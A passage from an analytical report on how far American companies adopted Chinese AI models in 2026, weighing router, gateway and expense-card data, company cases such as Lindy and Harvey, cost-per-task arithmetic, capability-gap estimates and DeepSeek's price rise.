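CNBC's two articles give conflicting figures for February. According to Exame's account of the September article, Chinese models had 6 to 13% of companies' tokens that month, while the July article puts their share at American companies above 30% in every week from February 8. The September article's data cover companies in the United States, Europe and the Global South, and the top of the September range, 67%, is also the figure for the Global South. Each range therefore probably runs from the region with the lowest share to the one with the highest. But that would still put the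 share at American companies at 13% or less in February.

Timing doesn't explain the conflict either. Even if American companies had used no Chinese models in the first week of February 2026, three weeks at 30% from the 8th on would bring the month's average to more than 22%. So the two articles' figures must cover different customers or different traffic, or one of them is wrong. OpenRouter might have supplied figures for all American business accounts in July and only for larger ones in September, but that is a guess.

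The July version fits better with the figures for the surrounding months. A share of 13% or less in February would mean that American companies' use of Chinese models fell by about a third after mid-January and then recovered sharply. Between February and the summer, the share slightly less than doubled according to the July version and more than quadrupled according to the other, but in both cases Chinese models ended up processing well over half of American companies' tokens on the platform.

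### Customers worldwide

Many reports that repeat these figures omit that they cover only American companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presented CNBC's July figures as shares of all the platform's traffic. AI Central kept the American scope but described a share of one router's tokens as "nearly half of US enterprise AI traffic".

On OpenRouter, American companies' use of Chinese models was close to the worldwide average by mid-2026. Exame reports that Chinese models then accounted for about 61% of all tokens on the platform, and that American companies supplied about half of its volume. If Chinese models' share was 58% among American companies, it was about 64% among everyone else. That is a much smaller difference than Dunivin found among scientists, whose use of Chinese models depended heavily on whether they had links to China. Chinese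 models overtook American ones among all OpenRouter customers in February, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026), and among American companies in March, according to Wallstreetcn.

The autumn figures that Chinese media publish every week cover customers everywhere, and they need care for another reason:

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
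| September 7–13 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |

The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October row from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. As with the November week, the national totals appear to include only the most used models. More than a third of all tokens are therefore not assigned to a country, and the percentages are minimums. The September figure of 48% is at least nine points below the range that CNBC gave for companies one week later, which suggests how much the ranking may leave out.

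Counting only the top models understates American models' share in particular, because their customers seem to spread their work over many models that don't make the list. In the table, Chinese models are ahead by more than four to one for the same week in October. But the Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, reports that Chinese models had about 48% of requests that week, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3%.

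OpenRouter's total traffic also grew, from 7.18 trillion tokens in the week ending November 24, 2025, according to Yicai Global, to 210 trillion in the corresponding week a year later. The three American models on the November 2026 list processed more than two and a half times as many tokens as the entire platform had a year before. So American developers lost most of their share of OpenRouter, but their models processed more tokens there. Many of the tokens that Chinese models gained must be for work that nobody sent through OpenRouter in 2025, and some of that work might not have been worth doing at American models' prices.

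### Spending on Vercel's gateway

Vercel publishes monthly shares of tokens and spending for its AI Gateway. According to Exame, it gave CNBC no breakdown by country, so its figures include an unknown number of foreign customers. "Open-weight" here refers to models from the four Chinese developers that serve their own models on the gateway.

| Share of Vercel's gateway, 2026 | April | June | July |
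|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' tokens | 11% | 29% | 36% |
| Open-weight models' spending | under 4% | just under 4% | 8.6% |
| Four largest American laboratories' spending | at least 93% | 95% | 89% |

On Vercel's AI Gateway, the shift began in May, three months later than on OpenRouter, mostly because DeepSeek's V4 models became available there that month. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows DeepSeek's share of tokens rising from less than 1% in April to 17% in May. By July it was a quarter. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed because its tokens were so cheap. In June, the Chinese developers' models accounted for nearly a third of customers' tokens but only about 4% of their spending.

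Vercel attributes the whole increase in open-weight spending in July to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, even though they cost customers more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. It calls them the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work previously done by closed models. That is more serious for American laboratories than DeepSeek's growth, which had mostly added volume at the lowest prices.

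Even so, the American laboratories' income on the gateway, measured at list prices, grew by about 28% in July. Their share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89%, but total spending rose by 37%. About a fifth of the additional spending went to the four Chinese developers, more than twice their share of the total.

Google accounted for most of the decline in the American laboratories' share of spending, and its share of tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7% in a single month. Vercel attributes the reversal mainly to consumer products such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek's share more than tripled. In coding, DeepSeek's models processed almost a third of the tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending.

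Chinese models' share of tokens on Vercel kept rising in August, reaching 55% for the month, up from 11% in January, according to Exame. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record 62% for open-weight models on August 22. One day's record is weak evidence of a lasting level, but the monthly figure puts Vercel close to OpenRouter, whose customers had started using Chinese models earlier.

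Some of the growth was experimentation. Harpreet Arora, who runs Vercel's infrastructure for AI agents, told CNBC that GLM 5.2's daily tokens grew about 27-fold in its first full week, while its number of customers grew about 80-fold (许, 2026, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*). The average new customer was therefore sending much less work than the early ones had, and many were presumably trying the model out. Vercel's customers change models readily. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four shifted at least a tenth of their usage between models.

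### How many businesses pay for access

Data from routers shows what their customers do, but not how many American businesses are among them. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense-management software, can see which AI companies its clients pay. Its monthly AI index uses billing data from about 70,000 companies, according to Willison (2026).

Ramp cannot see which models a business runs on a router or hosting service, so it counts businesses that pay for any service giving access to many models, including Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 4.5% of businesses that spend money on AI paid for such a service in January 2026, and 5.8% in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) gives a share of 6.1% for July, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives 6.4% for August. Among all businesses in the index, 3.6% paid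 for such a service in August, compared with 43.8% that paid Anthropic and 39.8% that paid OpenAI.

These numbers are compatible with OpenRouter's 58%. An American company that pays for OpenRouter should count among Ramp's 6% if it is a Ramp client, and the 58% is a share of only the tokens that some of those companies send through OpenRouter. In June, 96.4% of the platform users in Ramp's data also paid OpenAI or Anthropic directly, and OpenRouter does not count tokens bought that way. If a company sent 58 million of its 100 million OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models and another 200 million tokens directly to Anthropic, Chinese models would have only 19% of its total.

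The platform users also spend unusually heavily on AI. Their median spending in June was $248 per employee, up 21% from May and about 23 times the median of $10.59 among businesses that buy AI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concludes that cheaper models may let these firms do more with AI rather than spend less on it. Ramp's figures can't show whether the firms would have spent more without the cheap models, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a general move away from American laboratories. Companies buying AI for the first time still chose American suppliers in July.

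Kharazian believes that true use of open models is probably lower than 6.4%, since the platforms also sell access to closed models and some customers may use nothing else. That is a fair correction, but Ramp's count also leaves out some use. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services offer Chinese models, according to Quartz. A business that uses DeepSeek through Amazon gets its bill from Amazon, so the count would probably miss it. The count would also miss a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines or buys a product with a Chinese model inside. Ramp's clients are also not a random sample of American businesses. The index is better evidence of the direction and rough scale of use than of the exact share.

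*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) bases its headline mainly on the rise in Ramp's data from 4.5% to 6.1%. The article's text more modestly describes "at least a minor shift", which is closer to what an increase of 1.6 percentage points in six months supports.

### What individual companies did

Named companies provide details that platform totals lack, but they often claim less than reports about them suggest. The clearest example is Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange. On June 28, 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, listed five ways the company was keeping its AI costs down. One was "experimenting with defaulting" to open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 on its internal gateway, as Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms* (2026) reports. Engineers could still choose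 another model for a task.

A default can matter a great deal because many people never change it, but Coinbase was experimenting with one, not switching the whole company. *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, nevertheless reports that Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to trim costs. AI Central says Coinbase runs 1,200 AI agents on Chinese models and has halved its AI spending. Armstrong's post, as quoted, supports neither number, and even if spending did halve, the other four measures may have contributed.

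Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, said in July that the food delivery company gave "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to Global Times. Fang said this combination did much better, and cost less, than an earlier arrangement that used only Anthropic's best models. With this arrangement, the Chinese model could easily process most of the tokens while Anthropic receives most of the money, the same pattern as in Vercel's totals. A few startups went further, including Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June.

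Airbnb's public statements moved in the other direction. In October 2025 Brian Chesky said that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Cheng reports that by July 2026 Airbnb was telling CNBC that it relied mostly on American models and made only "limited" use of Chinese ones. Both statements could be true, since customer service is only one of Airbnb's uses of AI. Airbnb may also have reduced its use of Qwen, or started to describe it more cautiously as officials in Washington took an interest. Articles that list Airbnb among the adopters should mention the later statement.

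Cursor's coding models show how a Chinese model can reach many American companies without appearing in any of these figures. Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 only after a developer discovered this in March 2026. According to Quartz, Cursor had used the model under a licensed partnership, and its executives said that Kimi had performed best in the company's own evaluations. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, publicly welcomed the result. Cursor therefore had permission to use the model but had failed to tell its customers. When it released Composer 2.5 in May, it named the base model from the start.

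A business that pays for Cursor and uses Composer is running a descendant of a Chinese model, but Ramp would record only a payment to Cursor. OpenRouter and Vercel would not count the tokens as Chinese unless Cursor sent them through one of those services under Kimi's name. If the business answered a survey in March, before the discovery, it might honestly have said that it used no Chinese models. After the disclosure, someone who had read the announcement could answer correctly, but the disclosure doesn't add the tokens to any count of Chinese model use.

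Other companies did the same in August. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, announced Thomson-1, a model for document review. Nolan reports that the company developed it from Snowdon, its own adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, and that it would take over work previously done with Claude. Harvey, an American legal software startup, announced a model based on Kimi K3 at about the same time. Replacing Claude with an in-house model takes revenue from Anthropic just as a switch to DeepSeek would, but if Thomson Reuters runs the model on its own servers, the change would not appear in router data or Ramp's proxy.

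### Startups and business as a whole

None of the platforms reports startups separately. OpenRouter's "American companies" can include both a two-person startup and DoorDash, and one large customer can outweigh thousands of small ones. The evidence best supports the claim that, by the summer of 2026, Chinese models had become an ordinary choice for startups that build AI products, compare models and buy them through a router. By then, OpenRouter's American customers as a group were sending most of their tokens to Chinese models. That does not mean that most startups used Chinese models, let alone relied on them. Casado's estimate of 16 to 24% of the founders pitching to one firm is still the closest available figure for the share of startups using them. It dates from 2025, before nearly all of the growth described here, so the share has probably risen since.

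The evidence suggests that only a small minority of American businesses buy Chinese models, and that their share is growing by a few tenths of a percentage point a month. Nearly all of them also pay OpenAI or Anthropic. The rise seems real, because OpenRouter, Vercel and Ramp each found it in their own records.

The share of American AI work that runs on Chinese models is unknown, both for startups and for larger companies. An estimate based on router traffic would have to be lowered to account for direct purchases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and raised to account for self-hosted models and products like Composer. OpenRouter was small beside OpenAI's API in late 2025, but by November 2026 it was processing about 30 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's traffic has surely grown too, so the 2025 ratio between the two can't be used to convert a share of OpenRouter's traffic into a share of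 the market.

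## Why companies switched in 2026: price, quality and reliable supply

Companies that buy AI through a router usually decide how good the result of a task has to be, then send the task to the cheapest model that is good enough. Harpreet Arora of Vercel described customers to CNBC in roughly these terms, according to AI Central.

A company has little reason to keep paying more once a cheaper model can do the task, but a model that fails the task isn't worth using even at a tenth of the price. This helps explain why low prices alone did little to raise open models' share in 2025. Tunguz (2025) examined OpenRouter's data that December and found that their share had stayed at about 22 to 25% for most of the year, apart from a brief spike, and concluded that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand.

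In July 2026 the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6%. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole decline came from changes in which models they used. A quarter of teams, typically those that had been paying well above the average, cut their cost per token by more than 30%. Another quarter, mostly teams that had been paying little, paid at least 20% more per token. Some of them had presumably found that a cheap model wasn't good enough, or had taken on harder work.

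Ramp's data also suggest that American businesses were moving to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports that the effective price these businesses paid peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March and had fallen to 68 cents by September. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, fell from 53% to 45% of usage in about a month. Some of the work that moved away from them will have gone to small American models rather than Chinese ones.

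### What a completed task costs

Price per token is a poor guide to what a company ends up paying, because a cheap model may write more, fail more often and need more supervision. The expected cost of one completed task is

C = (p × n + r) / s

where p is the price per million tokens, n is the number of tokens per attempt in millions, r is the cost of checking an attempt, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Each attempt costs p × n for the tokens and r for the check. A model that succeeds with probability s needs 1/s attempts on average, which is why the sum is divided by s. The formula assumes that someone catches every failure, and that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, independently of what happened before.

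In a hypothetical case, a strong model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 0.2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. A cheaper model costs $0.50 per million tokens, uses 0.4 million per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Strong model, per completed task | Cheap model, per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.22 | $0.33 |
| $1 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
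| $3.40 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $10 | $13.33 | $17.00 |

The cheap model saves money only if checking each attempt costs less than $3.40, or about three and a half minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Checking costs far less than that when software can test its own output, and far more when a lawyer has to read a contract.

By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement can move a lot of traffic at once. If a new version of the cheap model succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%, the break-even checking cost rises from $3.40 to $6.10. Every task with a checking cost between those two figures is now less expensive to run on the cheap model, although the model's price has not changed. The shift is even more abrupt at companies that set a fixed pass mark, because a model that gets none of the work may get all of it after a small improvement lifts it above the mark.

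Both assumptions are often wrong. A model that cannot do a particular task is likely to fail again on the fourth attempt, so the formula makes weak models look better than they are on hard tasks. Nobody catches every mistake, either, and the formula assigns no cost to undetected errors, even though the company may lose a customer because of one.

### Lindy: cheap work that nobody checks

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that handles email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Lindy spent more on Anthropic than on anything else, including payroll (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*). In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, saving millions of dollars. He called the model ten times cheaper.

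Škvorc's engineering account, *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, describes a slightly less sweeping change. Lindy moved most of the traffic for which it chooses the model, but Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs more intelligence, according to Škvorc. Costs fell by about 90% on the traffic that moved, not necessarily on Lindy's whole bill.

Lindy first replayed real tasks through several models, including GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek did best, and the engineers then adjusted their prompts until its scores roughly matched those of the old setup. Because success rates are about equal and no one reads each email before it goes out, the formula reduces to the cost of tokens, which is far lower with DeepSeek.

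Failures that no test had caught were the harder problem. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed the same kind of replay but did badly as soon as a small group of customers used it. One of them said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Lindy therefore introduced DeepSeek gradually, starting with its own staff and a few customers, and watched for several weeks whether people kept using the product. Škvorc considers retention the more reliable signal, because dissatisfied users may leave without complaining. He does not publish the retention figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well DeepSeek did by this measure.

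Lindy also found that the same model could score differently depending on who hosted it. Škvorc suspects that some hosts used quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, or had faults in their software. A startup that tests DeepSeek on one host and buys it from another may therefore get different results.

Crivello plainly switched to save money. He said he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* reports that he would even ban the Chinese models his company uses. Firetiger's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything* describes a similar move by a startup whose agents investigate software failures and whose largest service cost is also inference.

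Comment.io, a startup building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, reached the opposite conclusion. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that saving a few dollars was not worth it if his team spent two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. In the formula's terms, his r is very high. His p is also below the list price, because he buys American models through monthly subscriptions that he believes their makers subsidise. He expects to look at Chinese models when the discounts end.

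### Harvey: paying to raise the success rate

Legal work is expensive to check, so it is likely to be among the last kinds of work to move to a cheap model. Harvey, whose investors include OpenAI, tried to change that by improving such a model. On August 20, 2026, it introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had post-trained with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and adapts open models.

Harvey gave the model about 1,750 simulated assignments, each with a client's documents and a short instruction like one a law firm partner might give. A second model graded every attempt against a checklist written by experts. The training reinforced the attempts that scored well, with a small preference for shorter work. Harvey says it used no customer data.

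An attempt passes Harvey's own test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, only if it meets every item on a checklist that averages 50 items. Tenet passed 19.7% of the time and the original Kimi K3 10.8%, according to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. Fireworks AI puts the cost per attempt at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3. Each passed task therefore costs about $30 with Tenet and $52 with the original, before the cost of checking the work. Including that cost would widen the gap in dollars, because Tenet needs fewer attempts per pass.

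An earlier Harvey experiment, which Tunguz quotes, compared a post-trained Kimi K2.6 with Anthropic's Opus on 100 tasks. The Kimi model passed 15% and cost $84 in total, or $5.60 per passed task. Opus passed 14% and cost $954, or $68 per passed task. If these tasks were as hard as Tenet's, which is uncertain, the older Kimi was also much cheaper per passed task than Tenet. In that case, Tenet would be the better choice only when checking an attempt costs more than about $15, which is a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

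These success rates can vary with how the benchmark is run. Moonshot AI cites a run of the same benchmark by Artificial Analysis, the company that compares AI models, in which the original Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 14.2% and Kimi K2.6 passed none. Artificial Analysis used different software around the model and a different grader. A law firm choosing between models would have to measure s on its own work. It might find a draft useful even if it misses one item in fifty, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

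Harvey calls its Tenet model a research preview and says it still needs more computing capacity to bring the work into production. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* was therefore premature in saying that Harvey had stopped renting the technology its business depends on. So far the case shows that a startup can substantially improve a Chinese model for specialised work, but not yet that its customers will prefer the result.

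### GLM-5.2 and the rush to new releases

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Vercel reports that the model's daily tokens on its gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month, and that it was the eleventh most used model there in the last week. The rank is more informative than the growth figure, because growth measured from a model's first day always looks large.

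DeepSeek's models cost less than a tenth as much per token as GLM-5.2, and customers who wanted only a low price could already use them. GLM-5.2's surge therefore suggests that a good deal of work was too hard for DeepSeek but did not need Opus, and that no Chinese model suited this work until June. Vercel goes further, concluding that DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing" because buyers sort models by task first and compare prices only within a tier. Lindy's experience counts against a strict version of this claim, because the company moved work from Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced American model, to DeepSeek's cheapest model after finding that the work had never needed Sonnet.

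Much of the early use may not last. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* describes Vercel data from November 2026 in which use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Tunguz finds that use on OpenRouter also surges after releases, but that total volume then settles at a higher level than before. Customers seem to abandon particular models quickly but keep using open ones.

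It is also unclear how much of this work American laboratories lost. When Kimi K3 arrived in July, use of older Kimi models fell only slightly, and Vercel concluded that the demand was new. But that comparison covers only Moonshot's own models, so customers may still have sent K3 work they would otherwise have given to Claude.

### How far behind the models are

Most comparisons express the capability gap in months. An evaluator finds the American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counts the time between their releases.

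CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, giving each field equal weight. It then combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

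On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on mathematics, science questions and a well-known test of fixing software bugs. It scored far lower than GPT-5.5 on three other tests: 44% against 78% at rewriting whole programs in another language, 46% against 79% at abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% at cybersecurity challenges. Two of these three tests are not public, so outsiders can't check them, but developers can't train models on the questions either, which is a good reason to give the results weight.

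DeepSeek's own technical report had implied a gap of only two months, but the company chose the benchmarks in that report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so its figure is more trustworthy. Still, a startup that mainly needs bug fixes may notice little of the gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the program-rewriting test GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers, so customers using Z.ai or another host may get different results.

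Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of economically useful work into one index. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 51 for GLM-5.2, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from other versions of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. In *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), the venture capital firm Activant Capital interprets the index as placing GLM-5.2 roughly where GPT-5.2 stood six months earlier. This agrees with CAISI, but the comparison is valid only if both models were scored on the same version of the index.

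Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The gap for leading open-weight models was six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Chinese model | American model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
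| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | several closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Activant Capital, from Artificial Analysis | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

Excluding DeepSeek's own figure, estimates of the gap range from four to eight months. They don't establish whether it is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* concluded from CAISI's DeepSeek report that it is, and limits on Chinese laboratories' computing power could widen it, but AISI found the gap narrowing in the one field it studied.

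For a startup choosing a model, whether a Chinese model can do the job matters more than how far it trails the best American one. If Chinese models stay six months behind while all models improve, they will still become good enough for more tasks, so their share of use can rise even if the gap never narrows. Eugene Cheah, whose company Featherless hosts open models, told NPR that many of the groups using them are "perfectly fine" being one generation behind.

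CAISI also compared costs and found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was similar to V4 Pro in both price and ability. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That advantage is much smaller than Lindy's 90% saving, partly because CAISI chose a cheap American model and Lindy had been paying for a more expensive one.

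CAISI's comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out the cost of failed attempts. It also used DeepSeek's full launch price of $3.48 per million output tokens, although the company was charging a promotional $0.87. If the same percentage discount applied to input tokens, V4 Pro would have been cheaper than the other model on all seven benchmarks, by 65% to 88%.

### DeepSeek raises its prices

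The promotion was due to end on May 31, 2026, but that month DeepSeek said it would make the lower prices permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. It still raised them, effective August 16. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) lists the new rates.

| Price per million output tokens | Before | Peak hours | Other hours |
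|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", probably because it was short of computing power. According to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, demand was outpacing supply, and Z.ai had already raised its prices three times that year and Tencent's cloud service twice.

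DeepSeek's price increase affected most American customers less than headlines about a fourfold increase suggested. The higher rate applies on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. In New York, those hours fall between 9 p.m. and midnight and between 2 and 6 a.m. in summer, so a startup whose customers work American office hours would mostly pay the lower rate, about 2.3 times the old price. A startup that buys from an American host, as Lindy does, pays that host's price.

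Use did not visibly fall after DeepSeek raised its prices. Six days after the increase, open-weight models reached a record share of tokens on Vercel's gateway. Their share of spending there also rose, to 14% for August, TechCentral.ie reports. Shortly before the increase, two editions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash together processed 11.31 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, probably in one week, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. In the week of October 5 to 11, the newer V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion tokens there, up 60% in seven days, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times.

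These figures don't show that customers ignore price. V4.1 is a different model, the whole platform was growing quickly, and the Vercel shares cover four Chinese developers. Some of the use was also free. On August 1, V4 Flash processed 8 trillion tokens through the coding tool OpenCode, 5 trillion of them for people who paid nothing. A clean test would track paying customers' use of one unchanged model before and after August 16, but no published figures do that.

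The cost per completed task suggests why many companies would have stayed despite a price increase. If the hypothetical cheap model's price rises from $0.50 to $2, a completed task that nobody checks still costs $1.33, compared with $2.22 on the strong model. When people do check the work, the cheap model costs less overall only if checking costs less than $1.60 per attempt, down from $3.40 before the increase. Work with checking costs between those two amounts would therefore become cheaper on the strong model, while fully automated work would remain cheaper on the cheap one.

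DeepSeek's more immediate competitor was a cheap American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. After an 80% price cut on July 30, Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens, which was less than DeepSeek's V4 Flash at peak hours but more than V4 Flash during the American working day.

### The June withdrawal

Companies also care whether a model will still be available next month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The export-control suspension began three days later and lasted until July 1. AI Central reports that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during those weeks, and attributes the surge to businesses discovering that cheaper alternatives were good enough.

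Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days, too short a time for many companies to come to depend on it. On Vercel's gateway it received 22 requests for every 100 to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The obvious substitute for most customers was the Anthropic model they had been using the week before.

The timing of the shift also does not fit AI Central's claim well. DeepSeek's big jump on Vercel came in May, before Fable 5 existed, and its share of tokens there grew by less than six points in June. On OpenRouter, the largest jump among American companies came in July, after Fable 5 returned. GLM-5.2 was released four days into the suspension and would have drawn customers even without it.

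The large share of new teams using Fable 5 in July does not prove that earlier customers left. When the model came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Vercel takes this to mean that the customers had changed even though the work returned. But new teams had 31 days to try the model in July, while the first teams had only four in June. If 100 teams used it in June, and all of them came back in July along with 900 new ones, nine in ten July users would be new even though no customer had left.

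The suspension of Fable 5 may have led some customers to switch to Chinese models, but the published data give no good reason to think many did. Monthly market shares are not enough to determine whether the suspension caused anyone to switch. To find out, Vercel or OpenRouter would have to track which models the teams that used Fable 5 in its first four days ran during the suspension, and compare those teams with similar ones that had never tried it.

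It may still have changed how companies plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was then available to only about 20 organisations during a 13-day preview that the government had helped arrange, so within a month customers had seen two leading American models held back. Open weights offer some protection against that, but buying directly from a Chinese developer does not. DeepSeek gave its customers about ten days' warning of a price increase that could quadruple their bills.

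### Control, customisation and the cost of self-hosting

Nolan says that open-weight models cost less, give companies more opportunity to adapt them, and offer greater assurance that a company's data won't help train a competing product. The data concern is practical for a startup that builds on Claude or GPT, because its supplier may also sell a rival product.

Harvey wants to go further and let law firms build and own specialised models. In one experiment, Harvey and a startup called Engram trained a small Qwen model to remember a firm's files, using about 100 million tokens of invented client documents. The model found relevant past cases about as well as leading closed models, at a tenth of the cost per query. In another experiment, a retrained GLM-5.2 extracted information from documents more accurately than the best alternatives, also for about a tenth of the cost. Harvey ran these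 comparisons itself and has a product to sell. Building specialised models this way requires access to the weights.

A company that wants to adapt a very large model also has few American ones to choose from. According to a Hugging Face report cited by Global Times, the largest open model released each month by American laboratories had fewer than 130 billion parameters in five of the first seven months of 2026, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion in all seven. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the main attraction is the range of sizes, which lets a company match a model to its computing budget. Global Times is Chinese state media and has reason to promote this view, but the parameter counts are easy to check.

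Companies have to spend money adapting a model before it can save them any. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, which would cost roughly $1.1 million at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour, excluding legal experts' fees and engineers' salaries. Tenet saved about $22 per passed task compared with the original Kimi K3, so recovering the chip cost alone would take some 49,000 passed tasks, or fewer if checking is expensive.

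A startup that runs a model itself faces a similar problem, because rented chips cost the same whether or not anyone is using them. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a server with eight B300 chips, which costs about $29,000 a month at the same assumed price. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a startup would need to generate nearly 2 billion of them a month before Moonshot's charges matched the cost of the server, or somewhat fewer if input charges are included. It would also need staff to keep the server running and check the model's performance, since Lindy found that scores could vary considerably between professional hosts. NPR reports that many American users pay a hosting company instead. This keeps their data in the United States without the fixed cost.

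## September 2025 to August 2026: tests of security, safeguards and censorship

Public debate often treats four concerns about Chinese models as one: that a startup's data may leave the United States, that outsiders may manipulate a product built on the model, that the model may help people do harm, and that its answers may repeat the Chinese government's positions. Using an American host can address only the first of these.

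The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party combined two concerns in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) when it warned that DeepSeek's app sends user data to China and relies on a model that covertly censors information. The data warning is about the app, so it doesn't apply to a startup that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, but the censorship warning may still apply because training can build the bias into the weights.

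| Concern | What travels with the weights | What the host or deployer can change |
|---|---|---|
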